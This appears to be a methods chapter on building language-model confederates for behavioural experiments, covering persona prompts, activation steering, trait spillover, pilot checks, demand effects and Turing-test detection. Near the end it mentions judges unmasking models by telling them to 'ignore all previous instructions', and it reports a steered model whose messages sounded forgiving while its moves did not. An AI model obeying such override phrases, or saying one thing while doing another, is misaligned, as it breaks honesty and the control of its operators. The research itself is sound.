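Researchers can also train an existing model further on examples of how someone with the trait talks. This builds the trait into the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the prompt doesn't need to mention it. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, note that experienced users can get around instructions in a prompt fairly easily, which matters for a confederate because a participant might try to make it drop its character.

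*BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) raises another objection to many persona prompts, which often borrow lines such as "You are the life of the party" from the same questionnaires that researchers later use to test the model. A model can then get a high score by repeating its instructions, even though it doesn't go to parties.

To get more realistic examples, Li and colleagues started with about 846,000 Facebook posts and their authors' Big Five scores. They trained one text generator for each trait and used these to write 100,000 short dialogues, 10,000 each for the high and low levels of every trait. In one, someone with high openness is happy to pick up snacks on the way, while someone with low openness would rather stick to the plan. Models trained on these dialogues showed stronger traits on questionnaires than models with persona prompts did, and the correlations between their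 traits were closer to those found in people.

A separate classifier recognised the intended trait level in 80% of the posts from Li and colleagues' generators and 59% of those from GPT-4o mini with a prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. The generators had an advantage, though, because the classifier was trained on the same collection of Facebook posts as they were.

Fine-tuning gives only coarse control over a trait. Li and colleagues reduced the trait scores to "high" and "low", so a researcher who wanted a moderately agreeable agent would need new training data. Each training example is also a single reply in an everyday conversation, so there is little reason to expect the model to learn how an agreeable person plays the prisoner's dilemma.

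### Activation steering

Activation steering changes neither the prompt nor the model's weights. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to choose the next word. Steering adds to them:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is a list of the same length that represents the trait, α is a number that sets the strength and direction of the change, and h' is the result. Everything the model writes from then on depends on h' instead of h.

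To find v, researchers compare texts that show the trait with texts that don't. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) studies altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. Qwen answered 50 moral dilemmas, on topics such as giving to charity and helping coworkers, under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. Another model rated the answers, and Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs of altruistic and self-interested answers with a clear contrast. They averaged Qwen's activations over each answer, subtracted the self-interested average from the altruistic one in each pair, and took the mean of these differences as v. The subtraction removes most of what the paired answers have in common, such as the topic.

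Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. If altruistic answers average (4, 1) and self-interested answers average (2, 2), then v = (2, −1). An activation h = (3, 3) becomes (5, 2) when α = 1, (4, 2.5) when α = 0.5, and (1, 4) when α = −1.

Since α can be any number, the researcher can adjust the push as finely as they like. But α doesn't measure altruism, and its values can't be compared across studies, because doubling every number in v and halving α would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Frising and Balcells got gibberish when α went above 0.4 or below −0.4, while Sun and Zhang could go to about 3.

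If α is too large, the activations no longer resemble those from the model's training, and its writing deteriorates. Sun and Zhang saw grandiose language, reasons that didn't match the final choice, and occasional switches between English and Chinese. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that traits became stronger up to a moderate α and then weakened, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant as α increased. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), text deteriorated sooner when researchers steered models towards an extreme persona than towards neutral. A strongly steered agent may therefore differ from a mildly steered one in coherence as well as in the trait.

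Steering changed the model's choices in Sun and Zhang's study. In the dictator game, where one player decides how to split $100 and the other has no say, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and $55 at α = 3. Its explanations also changed, often using the word "kind" at α = 3 and referring to "utility" at α = −3.

Pushing the model away from altruism worked much less well. Negative values made it slightly more selfish down to about −2, but below that it offered more money again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the model. If so, a researcher who wants a selfish agent may need a separate v for selfishness.

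The model's reasons and moves didn't always change together. In a game where the model had cost another player $100 and could pay some of it back, raising α from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating of its answers but raised the payment by only half. In a trust game with a partner who had previously kept everything, steering towards forgiveness made the model's answers sound more forgiving, but it sent less money. Its answers described small amounts as a cautious first step in rebuilding confidence gradually. A researcher who read only the messages would have thought that the steering had worked. The study covers one small model, and another language model did the rating, so these gaps may be larger or smaller in other models.

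Activation steering isn't yet a good way to set up a confederate. It requires a model whose internal activity the researcher can access, which rules out most commercial ones. Frising and Balcells found that steering Big Five traits in Llama 3.3 70B worked reliably when the model had to choose from a list of statements about itself. It had little influence on open-ended writing, and other information in the prompt could easily override it. A confederate has to write freely, with a prompt full of information about the game. (Steering one trait may also move others, since *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites evidence that the directions for the Big Five overlap.)

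### Separating what the agent says from what it does

Because an agent's words often don't match its moves, the safest choice in a game is usually to control them separately. A decision rule makes the moves, and a language model with a persona prompt writes the messages. If the researcher only told a model to be "kind" or "unkind", participants would mostly meet partners who were either warm and generous or cold and strict, and nobody could tell whether participants were responding to the partner's tone or its moves.

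Suppose a researcher wants to know whether friendly talk makes people cooperate more, and whether the effect depends on how the partner plays. They cross two styles of language with two decision rules, which gives four conditions, and randomly assign each participant to one. The game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs Ana faced earlier ($3 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect, and $5 for a lone defector).

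Both decision rules have the same form:

1. In round 1, cooperate.
2. In every later round, defect if the participant defected in each of the last k rounds. Otherwise, cooperate.

The strict rule sets k = 1, which is tit for tat. The generous rule sets k = 2, so the agent overlooks a single defection. Here is how each would respond if Ana made the same six choices, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

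| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Ana earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | C | D | C | D | D | C | |
| Strict partner | C | C | D | C | D | D | $14 |
| Generous partner | C | C | C | C | C | D | $21 |

Ana would have earned $18 from either partner by always cooperating, but with the generous partner she can earn more by defecting every other round. The generous rule therefore changes her incentives as well as her impression of her partner. If people defect more against the generous partner, they may be doing so because it earns them more, even though they like and trust it.

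A language model writes the messages, and its prompt is the same in all four conditions except for one sentence. The shared part might read: "You are chatting with the other player between rounds. Reply to what they say in one or two sentences, using no more than 20 words. Never promise, threaten, predict or explain a move." The researcher then adds "Be friendly and show interest in the other player" for the warm style, or "Be reserved and matter-of-fact, and show no interest in the other player" for the cold style.

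Suppose Ana defects in round 2 and then writes that she is sorry and panicked. The four partners might respond like this:

| | Generous rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm language** | "Thanks for telling me, that sounds stressful!" Then cooperates. | "Thanks for telling me, that sounds stressful!" Then defects. |
| **Cold language** | "I see." Then cooperates. | "I see." Then defects. |

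Ana could take a friendlier reply, such as "No worries!", as a promise to cooperate. Under the strict rule, the agent would then seem to have lied, and the researcher would be studying broken promises as well as warmth. For the same reason, the program shouldn't send the next move to the language model. It should probably send past moves, or the agent will sound confused when Ana mentions them.

Banning the agent from discussing moves makes the conversation less natural, because one of the main reasons players talk is to say what they will do. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a GPT-5.2 chatbot or another person, classified messages by the game strategy they expressed and linked each strategy to the decision that followed. The researcher could instead let the agent state its rule truthfully, in a warm or a cold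 tone. Participants would then know the rule from the start, so the study would no longer show how they learn whether to trust someone.

To find out whether participants are responding to an agent's warmth or its generosity, researchers need less common combinations of the two, such as a warm partner who always retaliates. Some people may object that such a partner is artificial because warmth and generosity go together in life, but real people can be friendly and strict, or gruff and forgiving.

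### Characters that models play badly

Companies train language models to be helpful, honest and polite, which limits the characters they can play. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After training, the models scored about half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and a full standard deviation lower on neuroticism in questionnaires. A researcher who wants a rude or anxious agent is working against this training.

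Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well models could play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Other models scored the performances by deducting points for behaviour that didn't fit the character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The biggest drop was between flawed characters and egoists, so models had trouble with ordinary selfishness as well as cruelty. They also tended to replace manipulation with crude aggression. For example, one model that was asked to play a cunning queen and a suspicious king produced a shouting match.

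Yi and colleagues blame safety training, because models lost the most points on traits such as deceit and selfishness. This is plausible, but models lost about as many points when playing loyal characters as when playing manipulative ones, which weakens the evidence because models aren't trained to avoid loyalty. Villains may instead have scored lower because they are harder to write.

A restricted range can distort a study's results. Suppose participants in a trust game send $1 more for each extra point of warmth. A researcher who asks for a cold agent at 1 and a warm agent at 5 expects a difference of $4. If the model is never colder than 3, the difference will be $2, and the researcher may conclude that warmth matters half as much as it does.

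Models seem more limited in playing selfish or cruel characters through conversation than through game moves. In Ou and colleagues' trust games, models playing selfish characters showed less trust and reciprocity than people did, so they could at least keep money when told to. A decision rule avoids the problem altogether, since a few lines of code can make the agent defect in every round. For cruel or manipulative remarks, the researcher can write the important lines in advance or choose a model that plays such parts better. In Yi and colleagues' tests, the best model for villains, GLM-4.6, scored 2.96, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.48, although it ranked higher for general conversation.

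Outright refusals are harder to deal with. If an agent playing a selfish stranger declines to continue, the participant will probably guess that it is software. Dropping those conversations from the data could bias the results, because refusals are presumably more common with participants who provoke the agent. Researchers can find many refusals beforehand by having testers insult, plead with and question the agent. They can also give the agent a prewritten line, in character, to use instead of refusing.

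## Checking that only the intended trait changed

Changing one word in a prompt can alter an agent in several ways at once, as in the earlier example of "cold" and "warm". Researchers therefore have to check for unintended changes as well as the intended one.

### The one-trait assumption

Studies that vary one trait at a time assume that the trait setting affects participants only through the intended trait. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this. It shows that the setting caused a difference, but the setting includes everything the prompt changed, whether or not the researcher noticed.

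Survey experiments have the same problem. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses a study of whether people are less willing to attack a democracy. Respondents who read that an imaginary country is "a democracy" are also more likely to think it is in Europe, so their answers may partly reflect how they feel about Europe.

Their notation also works for AI confederates. Let Z be the trait setting, D the intended trait as participants perceive it, B everything else they believe about the partner, and Y their behaviour. The researcher controls Z and measures Y, but wants to know the effect of D. For that, B has to be the same at every setting:

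B(Z = warm) = B(Z = cold)

If B differs, the effect of Z on Y may be larger or smaller than the effect of D on Y, or have the opposite sign.

Changing one trait of an AI confederate can also change something else in two ways. The prompt may alter other features of the agent, such as how much it writes, or participants may infer something from the trait itself, for instance that a warm partner is probably honest. Such an inference isn't always a flaw. If warm people generally win trust by seeming honest, the inference is part of how warmth works, and removing it would understate the effect. Dafoe and colleagues therefore recommend placebo tests, which ask participants about things that the trait would not change in real life, such as a warm partner's age or home country.

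Asking participants how warm the partner seemed also doesn't show that only the intended trait changed. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a feature of a text can influence people without their noticing it.

Psychologists often skip such checks. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* describes a review of 348 experimental manipulations from 49 social psychology articles. For 48% of them, the researchers relied only on the manipulation appearing valid. A third had a manipulation check, which measures whether participants perceived the trait as intended. A check can also test whether other attributes stayed the same (*How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*), but the standard kind measures only the intended trait.

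### Spillover to other traits

Trait spillover is an unintended change in an agent's other traits or behaviour when a researcher changes one trait setting. The most systematic study is Hunter, Terry and colleagues' *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026). They raised each of 24 traits in turn, using prompts, examples and two kinds of further training, and had another model score the results on all 24. On average, each of the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the intended one. Some of this is unavoidable because traits such as power-seeking and self-preservation overlap. The other traits also moved more when the intended trait moved more, so researchers who choose extreme settings to get a clear effect will probably get more spillover.

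Spillover is hard to predict. Training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and less caring towards the user, the opposite of what one would expect from research on human personality. When Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the spillover from training on examples, its best forecasts had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the results. Spillover from prompts was more consistent, with a correlation of 0.83 between one model and another. A researcher who uses prompts may therefore see similar side effects after switching models, but still has to measure them.

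Activation steering has the same problem. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered 13 models step by step along each Big Five trait and measured the other four. The intended trait changed most, but the others tended to change with it. The correlations between the intended trait and the others had an average strength of 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. These figures show how regularly the other traits moved, not how far. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that models steered towards agreeableness also agreed more with stereotypes. In a study of moral judgement, an agreeable confederate might therefore also be more prejudiced.

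### Changes in what the agent writes

In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether language models could serve as "controllable virtual confederates". They prompted GPT-4o mini to be extraverted or introverted and had it talk to a copy with no personality prompt, ten times in each of two scenarios. In an ice-breaking chat, the extraverted agent averaged 91 words per reply and the introverted one 56. In a dispute over a refund, the averages were 56 and 41.

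In the ice-breaking chat, the extraverted agent also used about five times as many words expressing certainty as the introverted agent, and twice as many expressing positive emotion. In the dispute, it used more negative words. An extraverted confederate might therefore seem cheerful in one study and angry in another.

Thirty people then watched videos of the agents, with voices and gestures, and rated the extraverted ones as more extraverted. The agents would have passed an ordinary manipulation check on those ratings, even though one talked 60% more than the other in the ice-breaking chat. Talking a lot is part of being extraverted, so a researcher studying how people respond to extraverts should probably leave the difference in. A researcher studying sociability apart from the amount of talk should give both agents the same word limit.

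### Changes in the agent's moves

In a game, the prompt may change how the agent plays as well as how it talks. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) examines this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers first gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a Big Five questionnaire 20 times each. All three scored about 4.25 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with 3.66 for people. The models then played 100 trials of ten rounds against scripted opponents that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit for tat or grim. The researchers set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and kept the other four at the model's own scores.

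Agreeableness affected cooperation more than any other trait. When it was set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even with the opponent that always cooperated. When it was set to 5, GPT-4o cooperated so often with the defecting and random opponents that it earned less than at any other setting, while GPT-5 was more careful with them. If these agents were confederates, every participant with a disagreeable partner would face constant defection.

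The wording of the prompt probably explains much of this, as with the earlier adjective lists. It described a very disagreeable agent as "strongly prioritizing self-interest" and a very agreeable one as "highly cooperative and trusting". The models' own scores were also already in the "generally cooperative and trusting" range, so a setting of 5 was only slightly above them, while 1 was far below.

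Even an accurate personality description changed GPT-5's moves. With no personality prompt, it often defected in the last round. When the prompt contained its own questionnaire scores, it cooperated almost every time with the three opponents that cooperated or reciprocated. This is another reason to give the control agent a trait prompt.

Agents may also express a trait through moves that people with the same trait wouldn't make. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in 248 role-played disputes between a buyer and a seller over a refund, bad reviews and an apology. Each side got a score for how well the outcome met their priorities. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash personalities drawn from the human participants' range, and ran 250 to 500 disputes per model. More agreeable agents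 scored significantly lower in all three models, but no trait significantly predicted the score among people.

An agreeable confederate might therefore give in much more readily than an agreeable person would. But Kwon and colleagues also made agreeable agents value an apology more, based on a pattern in the human data. Since the score depended on each agent's priorities, this may explain part of the difference. The human sample was also smaller, so a weak effect could have gone undetected. The researchers did not test whether rewording the prompts would change the results.

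### Changes between tasks and during a conversation

A trait setting that works in one task may be weaker in another. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) used the same high and low prompts for each Big Five trait in four tasks, always with a neutral model as the partner. Another model then rated the conversations. Its ratings of the high and low agents differed most in small talk and in a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and less in a refund dispute and in comforting someone. A researcher who checks an agent in small talk and then uses it in a negotiation may therefore have a weaker manipulation than the one they measured.

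The prompts also affected how the conversations ended. In the refund dispute, highly agreeable buyers gave up more than 40% of the refund, while disagreeable ones mostly gave up less than 10%. In the artworks task, extraverted agents reached agreement 80% of the time and introverted ones 40%. The agreement rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten conversations per setting, so they are imprecise. Even so, a participant who trusts an extraverted partner more may simply be pleased that they reached agreement.

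The trait may also fade or change during the conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself, and many repeated games last longer than that. The topic also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models stayed close to their usual assistant character when discussing code or writing, and moved furthest from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy, which are closer to what people discuss in studies of trust and moral judgement.

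Fine-tuning may reduce drift. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated public meetings and measured how recognisable each speaker was. This measure drifted by 0.128 on average with prompts alone and by 0.080 after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models did better in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

### Testing the agent before the study

Researchers can find most of these problems without any participants. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* recommends checking a manipulation in a pilot study, because a failure there costs much less than one in the real experiment. For an AI confederate, the pilot could work like this:

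1. **Choose the pass marks.** Decide how much the intended trait must differ between settings and how much everything else may differ. Researchers who do this after seeing the results will be tempted to accept whatever they got.

2. **Run every setting against the same scripted partners.** Include a friendly one, a rude one, one who gives one-word answers and one who asks whether the agent is a machine. In a game, add opponents like those that Sakai and colleagues used. The script has to stay fixed, because a partner that adapts to the agent can create differences of its own. Make each conversation as long as the real ones will be.

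3. **Have blind raters score the messages.** The raters shouldn't know the setting or see the agent's moves. They should score unintended traits as well as the intended one, and guess the partner's age, gender and education as placebo tests. A language model can do much of the scoring, but people should rate a sample too.

4. **Compare the text and the moves.** Count words per message, questions, apologies, spelling mistakes and refusals, and record how often the agent cooperates with each partner.

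5. **Check for drift.** Compare ratings of early and late messages. *SPASM* (2026) describes another method, which is to put the same questions to a separate copy of the agent before every turn and see whether its answers change. The questions never enter the real conversation. But an agent's description of itself may not match its behaviour, so this can't replace the ratings.

6. **Repeat everything with several paraphrases.** Each version of the prompt should pass by itself.

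7. **Fix what fails, then test again on new conversations.** A prompt that a researcher has adjusted to suit one set of partners may fail with others.

Here are some possible pass marks for a study of warmth in which a decision rule controls the moves:

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Warmth, rated from 1 to 7 | Warm agent at least 2 points higher |
| Competence and honesty, rated from 1 to 7 | Settings differ by less than 0.5 points |
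| Average words per message | Settings differ by less than 10% |
| Moves against the same scripted opponent | Identical |
| Gap in warmth, early and late messages | Changes by less than 0.5 points |

A pilot can't show that competence differs by less than 0.5 points merely by finding no significant difference, because a small pilot will often miss a real one. The whole confidence interval for the difference should lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For a 90% interval, and an 80% chance of passing when the settings really are equal, the number of conversations needed for each setting is roughly

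n = 17(s/m)²

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and m is the largest difference allowed. If s is 1 and m is 0.5, n is about 70. With only ten conversations per setting, the interval would extend about 0.75 points either side of the estimate, so the agent couldn't pass even if the average ratings were identical. Seventy conversations with a scripted partner cost very little, although paying people to rate them all could be expensive.

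Rewording a prompt affects some agents more than others. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) gave simulated participants the same information in three wordings. The score for matching human results varied by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the study. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), rewriting the prompts for greedy players in a bargaining game hardly changed the results.

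If the check shows that an unintended trait also changed, the simplest fix is to specify that trait, for example by adding "moderately competent" to both prompts or by setting all five Big Five traits instead of one. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) reports that specifying the relevant attributes of simulated people substantially reduced unwanted changes in those attributes. In survey experiments, however, Dafoe and colleagues found that specifying details balanced respondents' beliefs only about those details and closely related ones. Asking respondents to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't work, and telling a model to change nothing else probably won't either.

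### An agreeable partner who also cooperates more

Suppose a researcher skips these tests and lets a language model both talk and play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With a neutral prompt, the agent cooperates in 50% of rounds and participants in 45%. With an agreeable prompt, the agent cooperates in 70% and participants in 60%. The researcher reports that an agreeable manner raises participants' cooperation by 15 percentage points.

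But the agent's own cooperation rose by 20 points, and people tend to repay cooperation. If participants return half of any increase, the moves account for 10 of the 15 points:

15 = (0.5 × 20) + 5

Only 5 points are left for the agent's manner. If participants returned three quarters of the increase, nothing would be left.

The researcher knows the 15 and the 20, but not the 0.5. Regressing participants' cooperation on their agent's cooperation won't reliably estimate it, because the agent also responds to the participant. Suppose Ana cooperates in 80% of rounds and Ben in 20%, whatever their partner does. An agent that usually copies the last move will cooperate about 80% of the time with Ana and 20% with Ben. The regression then gives a slope of 1, as if participants fully matched any increase in the agent's cooperation, although neither responded to the agent at all. With that slope,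 the researcher would attribute 20 points to the agent's moves and conclude that an agreeable manner lowers cooperation by 5 points.

Comparing only participants whose agents cooperated equally often would make agreeableness look less effective than it is. Among participants whose agent cooperated in 60% of rounds, those with the neutral agent were probably unusually cooperative, because that agent usually cooperates less, while those with the agreeable agent were probably unusually uncooperative, because it usually cooperates more. Matching participants on only the agent's earlier moves has the same flaw, because those moves were already responses to the participant.

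The regression would work only if the researcher had measured everything that influences both players' moves. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) explains that randomly assigning the treatment, here the prompt, doesn't justify assuming this. Participants' general willingness to cooperate is hard to measure, and it affects nearly every move.

Randomising the moves solves the problem. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) suggests varying the treatment and the intermediate variable together when a researcher can control both directly, as is possible here. A program makes the agent cooperate at random in either 50% or 70% of rounds, regardless of what the participant does. The researcher assigns each participant to one of these rates and, separately, to a neutral or an agreeable manner. If the numbers above are right, participants should cooperate this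 often:

| | Agent cooperates in 50% of rounds | Agent cooperates in 70% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral manner** | 45% | 55% |
| **Agreeable manner** | 50% | 60% |

Participants can no longer influence the agent's moves, so Ana and Ben are equally likely to meet a cooperative partner. The effect of manner with the moves held fixed is 5 points, the difference between the rows in either column, and the effect of the moves is 10 points, the difference between the columns.

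The effect of manner may instead differ between the two rates. If an agreeable manner at the 50% rate produced only 47% cooperation, perhaps because friendly talk from an unreliable partner seems insincere, manner would add 2 points at that rate and 5 at the other. There would then be no single correct way to split the 15 points between manner and rate, so the researcher should report all four numbers.

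A partner that ignores what participants do is also unrealistic, and they may notice. Crossing language styles with decision rules such as tit for tat, as in the earlier design, makes the partner more natural. Because the researcher assigns the rules at random, comparing them correctly measures the effect of each rule. But the partner's moves under each rule still depend on what the participant does, so the comparison can't measure the effect of the moves themselves.

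For some questions, 15 is the right answer. Agreeable people probably cooperate more, and a researcher who wants to know how others treat them may not want to remove that difference. But the agent's extra 20 points would then have to match the real difference in cooperation between agreeable people and others, and the dispute study gives some reason to doubt that a prompt will achieve this.

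## Limiting demand effects

Even if an agent passes every check, participants still know they are in a study and may try to work out its purpose. A demand effect occurs when their guesses about what the researcher expects change how they behave. The psychiatrist Martin Orne drew attention to the problem in 1962, after looking for a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse to continue. He gave them about 2,000 sheets of random digits to add up and said he would return eventually. They were still adding when Orne gave up after five and a half hours. Even when they had to tear up each finished sheet, people carried on for hours, often because they assumed it was a test of endurance. Orne concluded that participants look for an experiment's purpose and usually try to help it succeed.

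Suppose Ana plays the trust game with a remarkably warm partner. She may decide that the researchers expect warmth to win trust, and send more money than she otherwise would. Someone with a cold partner may send less for the same reason. The result is then

observed effect = true effect + demand with the warm partner − demand with the cold partner

If warmth really adds $1.00, but participants' guesses about the study's purpose add $0.50 with the warm partner and subtract $0.50 with the cold one, the study will show an effect of $2.00. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) explains that random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the trait setting itself prompts the guesses. If the guesses had shifted both groups by the same amount in the same direction, the shifts would have cancelled out.

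Ana may also send more to please her partner. People want to please warm partners outside the laboratory too, so this isn't a demand effect. Sending more to please the researcher would be one, and it would distort the result.

### The experimenter's expectations

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal showed in the 1960s that researchers' expectations can affect their results. In one experiment, student experimenters asked participants to rate how successful the people in photographs looked. All the experimenters read out the same instructions, but those whom Rosenthal had led to expect high ratings got higher ones. In another experiment, students trained rats to run a maze. Rats that the students believed were bred for the task did better, although Rosenthal had assigned the rats at random.

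An AI confederate removes much of this problem. It has no professional stake in the result, and in a text conversation it can't give cues through facial expressions or tone of voice. It also needs much less information than a human confederate, since a researcher can leave the theory out of the prompt entirely.

If the prompt includes the hypothesis, the agent may act on it. A model that reads "this study tests whether warm partners win more trust" might try to help the researcher by telling participants how trustworthy it is. The prompt should describe the character and the rules of the conversation, but not the hypothesis, the other conditions or the behaviour that the researcher will measure. This may not be enough, because a model told to be extremely warm in a trust game could probably guess the hypothesis.

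The researcher's hopes can also affect the choice of prompt. A researcher who tries ten wordings on pilot participants and keeps the one that makes them send the most money biases the study as surely as Rosenthal's experimenters biased theirs. It is safer to choose the wording in a pilot with scripted partners, as described earlier, before any participant has sent money.

AI confederates also create some demand effects. Researchers can easily set a trait to an extreme that a human actor would probably find hard to keep up, and a partner who is "extremely friendly" in every message makes the hypothesis obvious.

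The agent label can be just as revealing, because people told they will play with "an AI" can guess that the study is about how people treat AI. They may then use their choices to express an opinion, such as defecting to show that a machine can't fool them or cooperating to seem open-minded. The label "another participant" doesn't suggest a topic in the same way, so demand effects are unlikely to cancel out when researchers compare the two labels.

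### Suspicion in only one condition

Participants can see through a false "person" label but not a true "AI" one, and, as explained earlier, their disbelief makes the label's effect look smaller. Suppose people cooperate in 60% of rounds when they believe their partner is a person and 40% when they believe it is an AI. If 40% of participants in the "person" condition act as if the researcher had said "AI", average cooperation in that condition will be

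(0.6 × 60) + (0.4 × 40) = 52%

The observed gap is then 12 points instead of the true 20.

Suspicion can also create a difference where none exists. Rubo and Neumann point out that some people who detect a deception still do what they think the researcher expects. Suppose participants who believe what they are told cooperate in 50% of rounds, whether their partner is labelled a person or a machine. If 40% of the "person" condition don't believe the label, guess that they should be nicer to a person, and cooperate in 65% of rounds, that condition's average rises to 56%, and the researcher will find a false machine penalty of 6 points. If the same 40% resent the lie and cooperate in only 30% of rounds, the average falls to 42%, and participants will seem to prefer machines by 8 points.

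Dropping the suspicious participants seems an obvious solution, but they may differ from the others in ways that matter. Suppose that each condition of the first example has 100 people, half of them trusting and half wary:

| | Cooperate with a believed person | Cooperate with a believed AI | Number who doubt the "person" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 trusting participants** | 70% | 50% | 10 |
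| **50 wary participants** | 50% | 30% | 30 |

The true gap is 20 points for both trusting and wary people. After the researcher drops the 40 doubters, the "person" condition has 40 trusting and 20 wary people, who average 63%. The "AI" condition still has all its wary people and averages 40%, so the measured gap is 23 points, which overstates the effect. Keeping everyone would understate it.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), participants took turns answering personal questions with a partner whose answers the researchers had collected beforehand from either people or a language model. The researchers excluded six of the 359 participants who were told their partner was human, because they doubted that the exchange was live. No one was excluded for that reason among the 179 who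 were told their partner was an AI. Excluding six people is very unlikely to have changed the result, but Vogel and colleagues' eye-tracking study lost one participant in eight because of disbelief.

A researcher can instead keep everyone and divide the observed gap by the share who believed the label. In the example, 12 ÷ 0.6 gives the correct 20 points, but only because the doubters behaved exactly as if the researcher had said "AI", which real doubters may not do. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, most participants suspected that both of their partners were chatbots, yet they still wrote longer replies to Sam, the one introduced as human. This may have been an automatic response to the label, as the article suggests. It may also have been a demand effect, because people who meet both a "human" and a "chatbot" can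 see what the researchers are comparing.

### How often people recognise a language model

How suspicious participants will be depends partly on how well people can spot a language model. The best evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Judges exchanged messages with a person and a model at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. If they had guessed at random, they would have picked the model half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of games when it had a persona prompt and in 36% when it didn't. In a later version that lasted 15 minutes, they picked GPT-5 with the same persona in 59% of games. They picked Eliza, a chat program from the 1960s, in only 23% of the shorter games and 17% of the longer ones, so they weren't simply careless.

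These figures also mean that judges took the real person for the machine in 73% of the games against GPT-4.5. Participants who know how convincing chatbots have become may doubt a human partner too. If so, participants can disbelieve the "person" label more often than the "AI" label even in a study where every label is true.

The judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to find it. Most experiments give participants less reason to look, and only one partner to judge. An older online game cited in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) may be a closer match because players judged only one partner, although they too were looking for machines. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when their partner was a model.

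Language doesn't reliably prevent a model from passing as human either. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish, partly because written Finnish differs so much from the spoken language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and three were undecided. With so few judges, a true rate of 60% for identifying the human could easily have produced this result.

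Message length is one of the easiest clues to a confederate being an AI to remove. People identified the AI agents in the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where the agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's. Segersven and Henttonen told their model to match the length of the human's answer each time. A word limit on a confederate's messages would have much the same effect.

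Writing style is a poor clue to whether a partner is human, although people rely on it heavily. When the Finnish judges based a verdict on style, they were wrong more often than right, usually because they took colloquial language as proof that their partner was human. Questions that tested known weaknesses of language models worked better. Jones and Bergen's judges did best when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. They were also more accurate when they noticed that a partner dodged questions or didn't know something an AI would know.

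Questions about human experience had less consistent results. They were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's test, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about subjects such as love and the weather. In Segersven and Henttonen's study, Finnish judges who relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, were right slightly more often than wrong. However, Jones and Bergen classified what judges asked, while Segersven and Henttonen classified what judges based their verdicts on.

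Longer conversations don't seem to help people much in telling AI from humans. The number of messages made no difference to accuracy in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who read group discussions picked out the human discussion 61% of the time, and did not do significantly better when the discussions were longer. Both results provide little evidence about a confederate that talks to someone every day for a week.

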